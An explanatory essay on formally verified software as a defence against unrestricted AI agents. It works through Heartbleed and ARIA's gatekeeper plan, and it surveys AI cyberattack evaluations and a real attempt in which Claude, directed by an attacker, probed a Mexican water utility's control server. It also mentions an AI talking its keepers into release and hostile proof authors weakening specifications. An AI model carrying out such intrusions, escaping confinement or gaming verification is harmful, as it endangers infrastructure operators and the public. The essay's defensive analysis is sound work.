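# Formally verified infrastructure as a defence against unrestricted AI agents

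## What would it mean to defend society with proofs instead of limits on AI?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program satisfies its specification for every input and state the proof covers. For decades only specialists used it, on a few small, important programs such as an operating system kernel and a C compiler. Some researchers now want to use it on a far larger scale, as a defence against AI.

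They worry about general AI agents, systems that pursue open-ended goals by taking actions across many domains. Such an agent, acting on its own or for someone hostile, could attack the software that runs power stations, banks and phone networks. Most proposals for dealing with this danger restrict AI through licences for developers, treaties, pauses or built-in technical limits. The hardening proposal would instead leave the development and use of agents unrestricted, and rebuild the systems they might attack on software with machine-checked proofs of security. If the proofs held and covered the right things, no message an agent sent to those systems would get it in.

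Peterson, Miller and Duettmann made an early version of this argument in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*. They expected knowledge of how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) to spread quickly, and some people to release such systems into the world. After that, the only limits on an AGI would be the rules that other computers could enforce against it, and those rules would be only as strong as the security of the computers enforcing them. They called better grid software by far their most urgent recommendation, but the upgrade they proposed was a stricter way of giving programs permissions, which does not in itself require proofs.

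*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) relies centrally on proof, because no system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. But it also calls for chips that will not run any AI program lacking a proof of safety, which is a severe restriction on AI. The pure form of the proposal goes further than the paper, since it would harden the targets and place no restrictions on AI at all.

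### Critical infrastructure and its software

US law defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets so vital that losing them would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy or public health. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) traces this wording to a 2001 statute. The federal government divides this infrastructure into 16 sectors, including energy, water, finance, health care and communications, and private companies own much of it. Deciding which assets qualify has been difficult. A federal database had 77,069 entries in 2006, including petting zoos, while a stricter list had 1,404 in 2021.

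All of this relies on software at several levels. At the lowest level, computers known as operational technology control physical equipment such as pumps, valves and switchgear. At a higher level, operators use programs to forecast demand and dispatch power. In *Safeguarded AI*, the plan of a British government research programme on AI-assisted verification, Ammann names candidates at both levels, from water treatment and power-electronics firmware to grid planning. Other software consists of shared components that hardly anyone thinks of as infrastructure, such as operating systems, compilers and encryption libraries. A flaw in one of these can affect hospitals, shops and post offices on the same day, roughly as the Heartbleed bug did in 2014.

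### One bug, worked through

OpenSSL is a free library that encrypts traffic between web browsers and servers. It implements *Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security (DTLS) Heartbeat Extension* (Seggelmann, Tuexen and Williams, 2012), a standard for checking whether a connection is still working. One computer sends a few bytes and a number giving their length, and the other sends the same bytes back.

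Because of the Heartbleed bug, OpenSSL copied back as many bytes as the sender claimed to have sent. Someone who sent one byte and claimed to have sent 65,535 got back that byte and whatever lay next to it in the server's memory, which might include passwords or encryption keys. NIST's *BF Specification of CVE-2014-0160 Heartbleed* puts the leak at up to 64 kilobytes per attack. Wheeler's *How to Prevent the next Heartbleed* (2014) lists Google, Netflix and the US Postal Service among the affected sites. It also describes a breach at an American hospital company that began with Heartbleed and compromised the data of an estimated 4.5 million patients.

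The written standard correctly told programmers to discard a message silently if its claimed length was too large, but the code lacked the check.

Take a simplified version of the service with a 32-bit length field (the real one has 16 bits). Let n be the length the sender claims, b the bytes that actually arrive, |b| their true number, and m everything else in the server's memory. The correct behaviour fits in a few lines:

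For every n from 0 to 2³² − 1, every byte string b and every memory state m:

- if n ≤ |b|, then reply(n, b, m) is the first n bytes of b;
- if n > |b|, then reply(n, b, m) is nothing.

This is a specification, a precise statement of what a system must and must not do. Its most important words are "for every".

A team could not establish this by testing every possible input. The length field alone takes about 4.3 billion values, which a machine running a million tests a second could cover in 72 minutes. But sixteen bytes of contents can take 2¹²⁸ forms, giving 2¹⁶⁰ combinations of length and contents. Testing them all would take about 5 × 10³¹ years at a billion tests a second, and real heartbeat messages can be up to 16,384 bytes long. Even for a program that only adds two 64-bit integers, Wheeler calculates that exhaustive testing would take 13.5 sextillion years on one processor.

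A sensible tester wouldn't test every string. They would say that the server treats all bytes alike, so one string can stand in for every other string of the same length. This is reasonable, but it is a claim about what the code does on all inputs, and the tester would have to start writing a proof to establish it.

In practice, the tests missed Heartbleed for more ordinary reasons. Wheeler explains that most test suites check that correct input gives correct output, and that the usual tools for measuring how much of a program the tests exercise cannot detect that a check is missing from the program. Better testing could have caught it. Vassilev and Celi argue in *Avoiding Catastrophes in Cyberspace through Smarter Testing* that readily available test technology can prevent bugs of this type, and engineers at the Finnish company Codenomicon did find Heartbleed with a fuzzer, a tool that feeds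 a program large amounts of malformed input. A Google team had found it twelve days earlier by reading the source code.

So the case for proof rests on the limits of testing, not on this bug having been impossible to find. When tests come back clean, a defender knows only that those tests found nothing. Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London, repeats Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can reveal bugs but never their absence, yet reports spending a decade on fuzzing because it worked on programs far too big to verify. That is a good tradeoff for ordinary faults but a worse one against an attacker, because, as *Subversion-Resistance for Free from Formal Verification* points out, an attacker often needs only one hole, while the defender has to anticipate them all.

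A proof treats n and b as unknowns, as in school algebra. The faulty program copies n bytes starting from the beginning of b. To prove that the copying is legitimate, one has to show that every position it reads, from 0 to n − 1, lies inside b, which requires n ≤ |b|. Nothing in the program guarantees this, so the proof cannot be completed, and the step that fails shows which check is missing.

Suppose we add a line that drops the message whenever n > |b|. If n > |b|, the program sends nothing, as the specification requires. If n ≤ |b|, the program copies one byte at a time, and after i steps the output holds the first i bytes of b. This is true at the start, when i is 0 and the output is empty. Each step reads position i, which is less than n and therefore inside b, and extends the match by one byte. When i reaches n, the output is the first n bytes of b. The argument doesn't depend on any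 particular length or byte, so a page of reasoning covers all the cases that testing could not reach.

This check is harder to write than it looks because computer arithmetic can overflow. The repair that Stephen Henson committed to OpenSSL adds up the bytes that a message of the claimed length would need and drops the message if fewer arrived. If a programmer reuses that test in the 32-bit version, a message with claimed length n needs n + 21 bytes: the extra 21 are one for its type, four for the length, and at least sixteen for random padding. But 32-bit addition wraps round to zero at 2³², so when n is 4,294,967,295 the sum comes out as 20. Every well-formed message is at least 21 bytes long, so the message passes the test and the server tries to copy four gigabytes that it never received.

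Only 21 of the 4.3 billion possible lengths trigger this. An experienced tester would probably try the largest one and catch it. Someone writing a proof about real machine arithmetic cannot miss it, because the step from "the test passed" to "the claimed bytes arrived" is false for those 21 values, and the proof will not go through until the programmer rewrites the comparison. (OpenSSL's own repair is safe, since a 16-bit length is too small to make the sum wrap.)

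### What a guarantee consists of

Every guarantee of this sort has four parts: a specification, an implementation (the program that runs), a proof that the implementation meets the specification, and a trusted computing base. The trusted computing base is everything that must be right for the guarantee to hold but that nobody has proved. It usually includes the processor and the boot code that starts the machine, and often the compiler that turns source code into machine instructions. It also includes the specification, because no proof can show that people wrote down what they meant.

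*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* concedes that we always have to trust something but argues that verification radically reduces how much we have to trust. That seems right, as long as one checks what the proofs cover. MITRE's *Utilization of Formally Verified OS (Micro-)Kernels*, guidance for makers of embedded devices, warns that the guarantees of a verified kernel such as seL4 cover only the properties in its specification, and only for particular configurations and hardware.

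The protection a proof gives also depends on which property was proved, since "verified" can refer to properties of very different strength. Memory safety means that a program never reads or writes memory outside what it was allotted. It would have stopped Heartbleed as it happened, but it would not stop a similar leak from a server that puts every incoming message in the same 64-kilobyte buffer and never wipes it. A visitor who sends one byte but claims to have sent 60,000 would get back the remains of earlier visitors' messages, all from memory the program was allowed to read.

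Functional correctness rules this out. It means that an implementation does only what its specification allows, and the specification above allows only bytes that the sender has just sent.

Security properties are statements about what an attacker can learn or change. For the heartbeat server, confidentiality means that for every n and b, and for any two memory states m and m′, reply(n, b, m) = reply(n, b, m′). If changing the secrets never changes the reply, the reply reveals nothing about them. Here functional correctness already implies confidentiality, because the specified reply depends only on n and b. In larger systems, functional correctness does not guarantee confidentiality. If a bank's specification lets anyone ask whether an account number exists, a functionally correct program will answer, and a thief can use it to compile a list of customers. Integrity, the property that nobody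 can alter data or commands without permission, is often more important for infrastructure, because an attacker who can open a circuit breaker does more harm than one who can read its setting.

### Proofs from untrusted authors

People write such proofs in a proof assistant, software such as Isabelle, Rocq or Lean that checks every step. Writing proofs by hand is slow. Princeton University's *Security check*, an article on Andrew Appel's work towards verifying the kind of code that contained Heartbleed, names expense as the drawback. AI models can now do much of the writing, though it may seem strange to rely on them in a defence against AI.

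Finding a proof may take ingenuity, luck and thousands of failed attempts, but checking one means confirming that each line follows from earlier ones by one of a fixed set of rules. The proof checker, the small trusted program that accepts or rejects a proof, does only this, and it needs no information about who wrote the proof or why. An AI that makes things up can waste computing time, as Donaldson says, but a wrong proof will not get through as long as the checker works correctly. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, thinks it is virtually impossible to get a wrong proof accepted, given how little code a checker contains. Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that a valid proof from a hostile AI is worth as much as one from a friendly AI.

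The checker does not protect against a bad specification. Suppose the untrusted author also writes the heartbeat specification and leaves out its second line, which covers the case n > |b|. The specification then requires a correct reply only when the sender states the length honestly. The original Heartbleed code meets that requirement, so an AI could prove that it does and the checker would rightly accept the proof, but the server would still leak memory to anyone who overstated the length. Ammann observes that as proof-writing grows, trust concentrates in the specifications and the assumptions around them, and people will have to read these carefully.

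### From one routine to a power grid

The heartbeat routine is a few dozen lines of code, and its specification is two lines long. A power grid or a payment network has vastly more code, from many suppliers and some of it decades old, and also involves machinery and staff. What can engineers prove about systems like that, and which parts stay in the trusted computing base?

Atlas Computing's *The Opportunity for AI and Formal Verification* argues that AI could make verification widespread in years instead of decades and give defenders a strong advantage in cybersecurity. But attackers also have AI and can start attacking the software in use now, so it is unclear whether verification will come in time.

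Proofs may not be enough, because a proof about a server's replies does not stop an agent from talking an engineer into handing over a password, or from doing damage somewhere nobody thought to write a specification.

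## Why would anyone choose hardening over restrictions?

A restriction on AI protects people only if nearly everyone obeys it. If nineteen countries ban a dangerous kind of agent and a laboratory in a twentieth releases one, all twenty are exposed to it. Hardening requires less cooperation. A water company that verifies its pump controllers is safer even if no other company or government does anything. Many supporters of hardening also distrust whoever would impose the restrictions, and this distrust shaped the idea from early on.

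### Checks and balances for machines

Peterson and colleagues presented their paper at a 2017 colloquium on catastrophic risk, and the Foresight Institute, a research organisation in California, published an edition of it in November 2018. They argued against a view they associated with the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. On that view, the first AGI might suddenly take over the world, so its makers must give it the right goals beforehand.

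Peterson and her co-authors thought this plan made human safety depend on settling philosophical questions that people have disputed for thousands of years, and that even if it worked, it would produce a benevolent dictator. Drawing on Karl Popper, they held that political philosophy advanced once people stopped asking who should rule and started asking whether there had to be a single ruler.

They wanted many AGIs instead, with different owners and purposes, and none able to dominate the rest. Their model was the US Constitution, which sets powerful institutions against one another on purpose. They added that anyone able to control the first AGI well enough to choose its goals should also be able to stop it from taking over.

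This balance fails if one AGI can break into the computers that the others, or their owners, rely on. So the paper treats cybersecurity as a precondition for everything else it proposes, including its restrictions. According to the paper, preventing biological attacks would take about as much monitoring as a pervasive surveillance state does. It favours a network of automatic monitors that would show people only information that met criteria agreed in advance, but those monitors would need secure software too.

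### Security against a smarter attacker

Their most important claim for the hardening proposal is that formal security is "independent of the intelligence of the attacker", a point Tegmark and Omohundro later relied on. Defenders therefore don't need to know how capable an AGI will be or when it will arrive. They gave the verified kernel seL4 as their best example, and argued that engineers could finish systems of this kind well before anyone built an AGI.

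They admitted that the seL4 proof assumes an accurate model of the hardware, and that a manufacturer could build a trapdoor into the chip. They also could not rule out Bostrom's worry that a confined superintelligence might talk its keepers into releasing it, but they didn't find it plausible that the keepers would be so gullible.

They were much more pessimistic about whether anyone would install secure software. They said most of the necessary techniques had existed since the 1960s and 1970s, but a multi-trillion-dollar industry had grown up without them. They thought a security mechanism that costs even 3% more than an insecure one is very unlikely to spread. They didn't expect a disaster to change this, because frightened organisations would spend more on whatever already counted as best practice.

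One proposed way around the problem is a "genetic takeover", in which a new system grows inside the old one and works alongside it until people can do without the old one. Personal computers displaced mainframes in roughly this way. Building codes do something similar when they require owners to reinforce a building against earthquakes at its next renovation.

Some advocates of hardening hoped that secure software would develop around cryptocurrencies, where thieves quickly exploit any weakness. In 2016 hackers took about $60 million from the DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on the Ethereum blockchain. The flaw was in the fund's program, not in Ethereum itself, and these advocates thought the program should have had a formal proof of correctness, or at least more review.

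*Gaming the Future* (Duettmann, 2024) contrasts physical walls, which a strong enough force can always break, with software boundaries, which can be perfect and cost almost nothing. It recommends building on seL4 partly because of how the kernel grants permissions. A program that sorts a list gets access only to that list, whereas on an ordinary computer it could usually delete all of its user's files. Older software can still run in a sealed compartment on top of seL4, where it can damage its own data but not much else.

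The book also contains more concern about the risk people pose than the paper did. It describes the human factor as an often neglected vulnerability, because someone with legitimate access can be tricked into misusing it.

### Defensive acceleration

The idea reached a much larger audience through Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. In November 2023 he published *My techno-optimism*, a 10,000-word essay that Fortune (2023) described as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Andreessen wanted technology in general to move faster, while Buterin (2023) proposed defensive acceleration, or d/acc, which means speeding up the technologies that favour defence.

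The case for hardening depends on the offence-defence balance, which is how hard it is to attack successfully compared with how hard it is to prevent an attack. If defence is easy, people can protect themselves without handing power to a protector. In a passage quoted by Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site, Buterin complained that both sides of the AI debate had too many plans that gave a small group "extreme and opaque power". He said that the "d" in d/acc (defensive accelerationism) could also stand for "decentralized" or "differential".

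Cybersecurity is only one part of d/acc. The essay also covers protection from large physical threats, very small ones such as viruses, and misinformation. A verified payment network would not protect against a pandemic, so a society following Buterin's plan would need several kinds of defence at once.

Duettmann presents her 2024 edition as background to many of the d/acc community's themes. But d/acc does not mean leaving agents unrestricted. In a heading in his essay, Buterin writes that AI is fundamentally different from other technology and deserves unique care. According to BeInCrypto's *Vitalik Cautions Over AI Totalitarian Future, Offers Alternative Approach*, he wanted to slow down potentially risky technologies while speeding up protective ones, and preferred AI that works with people rather than autonomous systems. In January 2025 he even discussed a temporary worldwide pause in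 large-scale computing.

Buterin returned to software in *A shallow dive into formal verification*, published on 18 May 2026. AI models had become so good at finding bugs that many people had concluded secure code was impossible. He was much more optimistic, as EtherWorld's *Vitalik Buterin Predicts AI-Secured Blockchain Future* relates, largely because of AI-assisted verification. He suggested dividing a system into a formally verified core and less important outer parts that run in sandboxes, which limit what a program can reach. An attacker who broke an outer part would still have to get through the core to reach anything valuable.

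He also borrowed Yoichi Hirai's phrase for this, the "final form of software development". *AI + Formal Verification*, a programmer's commentary on the essay, explains that programmers write low-level code to run as fast as possible. Such code is normally hard to read and check, but a proof shows that it meets a high-level specification.

### How ARIA changed its plan

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to restrict AI and now puts most of its effort into hardening. Its Safeguarded AI programme has a budget of £59 million. David Dalrymple, who designed the programme, published the first version of its thesis in February 2024.

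Dalrymple thought that the usual safety tests gave little assurance. An evaluator puts a finite list of questions to a model, and a user can always ask something that was not on the list. He wanted a guarantee of the following form, where I is an infinite family of plausible starting conditions and p is a small number:

For every condition C in I, the probability that the AI system behaves unsafely when it starts from C is at most p.

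His example of a safety requirement was that the system must have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of harming someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing.

To get such a guarantee, developers would put the AI system behind what Dalrymple called a gatekeeper. Suppose the system will balance an electricity grid. Engineers, with help from AI models, would first write a mathematical model of the grid and a specification of what counts as safe. Other AI models would train a controller designed to be easy to verify, and would search for a proof that the controller met the specification. The operators would use the controller only if a verified proof checker accepted the proof.

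Dalrymple hoped that the world's main AI powers would agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with guarantees of this kind. He modelled their decision as a game and looked for a Nash equilibrium, an arrangement in which no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. In his model, cooperation depended on how long the players would have to wait before using AI freely and how much money they could make from safeguarded AI in the meantime. He aimed for a wait of less than 15 years and earnings of more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI.

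The 2024 plan put restrictions first, to allow time to harden everything else. Dalrymple wrote that once safeguarded systems could defend humanity well enough against rogue AIs, it would be safe to unleash the full potential of superhuman agents.

In November 2025 ARIA abandoned part of this, just as it was about to choose a team to develop specialised AI for the gatekeeper. Dalrymple explained why in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he had expected. He thought ordinary commercial models would soon be able to do much of what the team was supposed to make possible, and that he would probably reject every applicant. ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't just stop, and the chief executive agreed.

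Dalrymple wanted to improve the tools for writing and checking proofs, and to demonstrate them on a verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control used to send signals along dedicated wires, but many of these connections now run over the internet. The firewall would protect these connections from intruders at each end.

The only reason given in the interview for the change is the speed of AI progress. Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, wrote in her May 2026 version of the thesis that a timely international consensus on gatekeepers had also become less likely. She therefore turned the programme towards making society more resilient. The £18 million meant for specialised AI went into open-source tools that large numbers of AI agents could use to write specifications and proofs. Cybersecurity became the first application, with a separate £20 million call for verified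 components.

Ammann's judgement about international consensus supports the hardening proposal less than it may seem to. It is a single sentence about politics, and she does not argue that restricting AI would be wrong or unnecessary. Dalrymple had expected an international agreement to provide time for hardening, but ARIA no longer waits for one before it starts.

ARIA also still depends on well-behaved AI. Ammann's approach doesn't require anyone to trust an AI's proof blindly, but she says that how much the models help people will depend on how aligned and reliable they are. One of her open questions is whether to assume that leading models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

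### Why defence could win in principle

ARIA's technical argument is stronger than its political one. Ammann's programme argues in its May 2026 call for proposals that defence has a fundamental advantage in "pure cyber" conflict, where attackers can only send data to a system, over a network or an internal connection. It says attackers are ahead now only because of how people build software.

Such an attack works by finding an input that makes the code do something its designers did not intend. Let A be the set of states that the specification allows, and let run(x) be the state that the system reaches after receiving a sequence of messages x. Then:

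- an attack exists if, for some x, run(x) lies outside A;
- a proof of security shows that, for every x, run(x) lies inside A.

If no message can make the code misbehave, there is nothing for an attacker to find. This is what ARIA means by a bounded attack surface. The number of possible messages may be unlimited, but they all have to pass through code that engineers can describe completely.

Removing every flaw matters more as attackers improve. Suppose a system has 20 exploitable flaws and an attacker has a 5% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance that the attacker finds none is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. For a better attacker with a 50% chance of finding each flaw, it is less than one in a million. Removing half the flaws raises that chance to only about one in a thousand. If the defenders remove all 20, there are none to find, however good the attacker is.

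Ordinary patching removes flaws one at a time, and new features add more. A proof can eliminate a whole class of flaws at once, at least in the part of the system it covers. An attacker can then try the layer below, since correct source code may be compiled into faulty machine code or run on a processor that leaks information. ARIA therefore wants to extend proofs down through compiled programs to the design of the chip. It concedes that engineers often can't do this yet, because manufacturers typically specify processor behaviour in ambiguous prose manuals hundreds of pages long.

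ARIA limits its claim by excluding four kinds of attack:

- social engineering, such as persuading an employee to reveal a password;
- misconfiguration, such as an administrator leaving a private service open to the internet;
- supply-chain compromise, such as a supplier shipping an update that somebody has tampered with;
- physical side channels, such as measuring a chip's power use to work out a secret key.

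It says these attacks are real and consequential, and that defenders need other protections against them. It also warns that the threat model, the list of attacker powers a defence is designed to withstand, may leave out a real route of attack. It therefore plans to pay a red team, a group hired to test systems by attacking them, to attack everything its verification teams build.

ARIA estimates that 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks worldwide comes from pure cyber attacks, a category that leaves out phishing, social engineering and supply-chain attacks, so most of the cost comes from the excluded kinds. The true share may be lower still, because ARIA does not mention excluding misconfiguration. Even so, pure cyber attacks would cost £1.5–2 trillion a year, based on a European Commission figure, cited by ARIA, of £5 trillion for the cost of cybercrime in 2020. These figures cover only crime,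 so one can't infer from them what share of possible catastrophes would begin with a pure cyber attack.

### The argument in four premises

None of these writers defends the pure form of the proposal. Peterson and her co-authors come closest. But one can put together a strong version from what they, Buterin and ARIA have written:

1. **The catastrophic routes run through systems that people can harden.** An agent cannot cause a catastrophe without getting past at least one of them.
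2. **Hardening arrives in time.** Operators protect enough of these systems before agents that could exploit them become widespread.
3. **The protection holds as agents improve.** A more capable agent cannot get through a defence merely by being more capable.
4. **The remaining harm is survivable.** Society can absorb and recover from whatever unrestricted agents do by other means.

If all four premises are true, society can survive unrestricted agents and does not need restrictions for that purpose. The argument needs all four, and if each independently has an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is only about 41%.

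The first premise is about catastrophes, so advocates don't have to show that hardening would prevent every fraud or theft. They can point out that an agent is software and has to act on the world through something else. To black out a region, it needs the grid's controllers. To make a virus, it needs DNA, which it might have to order from a company that screens orders. In each case, a defender can decide what to let through.

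Operators can harden their systems without replacing everything. A verified firewall could protect a pumping station whose own software is thirty years old, and a sealed compartment could hold a bank's old programs while engineers rebuilt the parts around them. A single verified encryption library could protect thousands of organisations. AI models lower the cost of writing proofs as well as the cost of attacks. Every operator can begin without waiting for a treaty.

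The advocates' clearest argument is for the third premise. A proof that covers every possible message also covers the messages that only a superintelligence would think of. Defenders who rely on patches have to keep up with attackers indefinitely, but a proof stays valid as long as its assumptions hold. Engineers can also reduce the number of assumptions by verifying the compiler and then the processor.

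Under the fourth premise, agents would still deceive people, bribe them and steal their passwords. But if each program and each employee can access only what a task requires, one stolen password gives access to very little. ARIA adds that defenders who no longer have to worry about pure cyber attacks could put their limited resources into countering other threats. The advocates can accept more crime than now, some of it serious, as long as no single deception gives an agent control of something that millions of people need to stay alive.

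## What can AI attackers do to critical infrastructure today?

Operators have less time to harden their systems if AI is already good at breaking into them. In November 2026, two OpenAI models broke into a simulated, carefully secured company network without human help in every run they completed. The network had no security staff, and tests on real industrial equipment have stopped well short of wrecking a waterworks. But progress has been fast. In April, the best model could get through a small, weakly defended network only some of the time.

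### From Mythos to Zero Energy

That model was Claude Mythos Preview, from the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic thought the model was too good at hacking to release to the public, so it gave access to selected organisations through Project Glasswing to help them secure their own software.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested Mythos Preview on a cyber range, a simulated network for practice attacks. The range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and typically takes security professionals about 20 hours. According to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*, Mythos Preview completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next-best model averaged 16.

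*Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version completed it in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, some of that improvement could be luck. The later version also completed "Cooling Tower", AISI's range for industrial control systems, in 3 of 10 attempts. No earlier model had completed that range.

A complete attack takes at least two skills, finding a flaw and exploiting it (turning it into a working attack). Blockport reports that Anthropic's testers found Mythos Preview could do both with previously unknown flaws when told to. Skill at exploitation alone is dangerous, because many operators take months or years to patch publicly known flaws.

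AI is also speeding up the search for new flaws. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in November that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI lets people find and fix flaws faster than ever. Much of that work helps defenders if operators install the patches.

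AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. Earlier ranges had a weak path for models to find, but AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that nobody deliberately put one in this network.

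The network had separate corporate, management and research parts. Its defences included a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and automated protection on individual machines, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). Each model started on a computer attached to the network, with no login for the company's systems. AISI told it to gain administrative control of the research part and left it to work out how.

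| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The model succeeded in all twelve runs, which is unlikely to be luck. If its true success rate on this network were 75%, it would succeed twelve times in a row only about 3% of the time.

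The models also formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired the tools they needed. AISI had never seen this on its ranges before. Its chief executive wrote that he had expected Zero Energy to hold out much longer.

### How far the result carries over

The designers made the test easier by mistake when they misconfigured a router, which let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. The test therefore doesn't show that the models could have got past those machines. But real networks are misconfigured too, even when experts have spent months securing them, as they had here. Attacks that exploit misconfiguration are one of the four kinds that ARIA excludes from its case for verification.

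There was also no security team, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion, only automated tools running on the machines. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run lasted more than 15 hours, which might give an alert team time to notice it, but some teams miss intrusions. When red teams from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, broke into two critical infrastructure organisations, only one's security team caught the initial intrusion (The Hacker News, *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing*, 2026).

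Zorz lists several other limits. AISI had turned off some Windows protections that worked badly inside the simulation, and the machines lacked the latest security updates. The network was small and used no cloud services, which is unusual today. Some differences from a real company probably made the attack harder, since the simulated one had no real employees to deceive and no forgotten old systems.

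AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do with the models. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its tests of attempts to get around those safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But a test without safeguards is the right one for the hardening proposal, because safeguards are a restriction on AI and the pure form of the proposal would have to work without them.

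Public accounts of the Zero Energy test mention no formally verified component. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) calls the network threat-modelled and its security design reviewed, but neither of these involves a proof. The models' targets ran Windows, which nobody has proved correct as a whole, though some part of it may be verified. So the result is strong evidence that good conventional security is no longer enough by itself, but we can infer very little from it about how well a verified system would have done.

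OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as "Critical" for cyber capability, and AISI said its results support that rating for both Astra models. A model qualifies under OpenAI's definition if it can either develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Zero Energy is mainly relevant to the second criterion.

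*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, describes a separate test of the model on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, up from 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite", so some real systems are evidently still too difficult, at least for GPT-6 Astra.

### Controllers and embedded devices

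An attacker who takes over a company's office computers can steal its files and stop its billing, but usually can't stop its pumps without reaching the operational technology, particularly the programmable logic controllers (PLCs). These are small, rugged computers that switch machinery on and off.

*Porting a PLC Exploit With AI Takes Hours and Hundreds of Dollars* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that researchers at the security company Forescout used Claude to adapt an existing attack from one model of WAGO controller to another. The work ended with the controller "bricked", or permanently unusable. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026), published the same day, reports that Claude could help hackers develop attacks on controllers used by water utilities.

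Ruining a controller does limited physical damage. The utility may have to run a pump by hand until it can fit a replacement. To burst a pipe or add too much of a chemical to a water supply, an attacker would need to keep the controller working but make it do the wrong thing, and would also have to defeat any mechanical valves or separate alarms meant to prevent that. Neither the WAGO experiment nor Cooling Tower shows that AI can do this. Cooling Tower used a simulated control system, so success there doesn't show what would happen to real machinery.

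In a broader study published in November, Forescout researchers gave an AI system ten widely used TCP/IP stacks, the software that lets a device communicate over a network. Geller (2026), in *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could*, reports that they found 99 flaws in 90 hours and estimated that the work would have taken nine months without AI. Nobody did the same work by hand for comparison, so the exact speed-up is uncertain, but even a much smaller one would matter.

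Embedded software of this kind is common in critical infrastructure, and a flaw in one stack can affect products from many manufacturers. Not every flaw gives an attacker a way in, since some only crash a device and others are in devices that an attacker can't reach. But the study found about ten flaws per stack on average, in software that people had been using for years. That strengthens the case for hardening, because patching flaws one at a time seems unlikely to remove them all soon.

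In August 2026 the US National Security Agency, CISA and other agencies warned about attacks on Siemens controllers. *Hackers Using AI to Target Siemens PLCs in Critical US Sectors* (Kovacs, 2026) describes these attacks as AI-assisted. *UK power facility disabled for days after suspected state-linked cyberattack* (Jones, 2026), published the same month, shows that a successful attack can seriously disrupt infrastructure, but it is not in itself evidence of what AI can do.

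### The attempt on Monterrey's water utility

The clearest account of AI turning towards operational technology in a real attack comes from Mexico. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to break into several government organisations. One target was the water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey area. Dragos, an industrial security company that helped to investigate, based its report *AI in the Breach* on more than 350 recovered files, most of them malicious scripts written by AI.

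The attacker got into the utility's office network in January and told Claude to explore it. Claude found a server that connected the office network to systems for monitoring and controlling equipment. The attacker had shown no previous interest in such systems and no real knowledge of them. Claude recognised what the server was, judged it a valuable target and tried a large number of likely passwords. None worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems.

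So the attack did no known physical damage, and we can't tell from it what Claude would have done with a working password. Dragos also concluded that the models had given the attacker no new industrial capabilities. The models mostly applied publicly known techniques, but much faster than a person would have. This is only partly reassuring, because the attack took place before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

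The case is also a problem for advocates of formal verification, because a password kept the attacker out, and a formally verified login page would have let in anyone who guessed it. Dragos recommends that utilities also watch their control networks for intruders and prepare to respond, because prevention alone will become less effective as models improve.

On 24 November, Britain's NCSC reported a marked rise since September in AI-assisted attacks. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, but automated hacking software, often combined with cheap open models, had lowered their costs. The agency also expects AI-powered attacks on the country's critical infrastructure within two years, according to NCSC's *Cyber chief*.

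### What makes an attacker adaptive

An adaptive attacker chooses a target after seeing the defence, retries with little effort and moves to the weakest layer. A strong front door will stop a burglar who has decided in advance to force it, but it may not stop one who first walks round the house, tries several windows and comes back the next night.

The Monterrey attack had some of these features. Claude picked out the server only after exploring the network, and it rewrote its tools within hours when they failed. Earlier attackers adapted too, but they needed skilled people, who are expensive, to do it.

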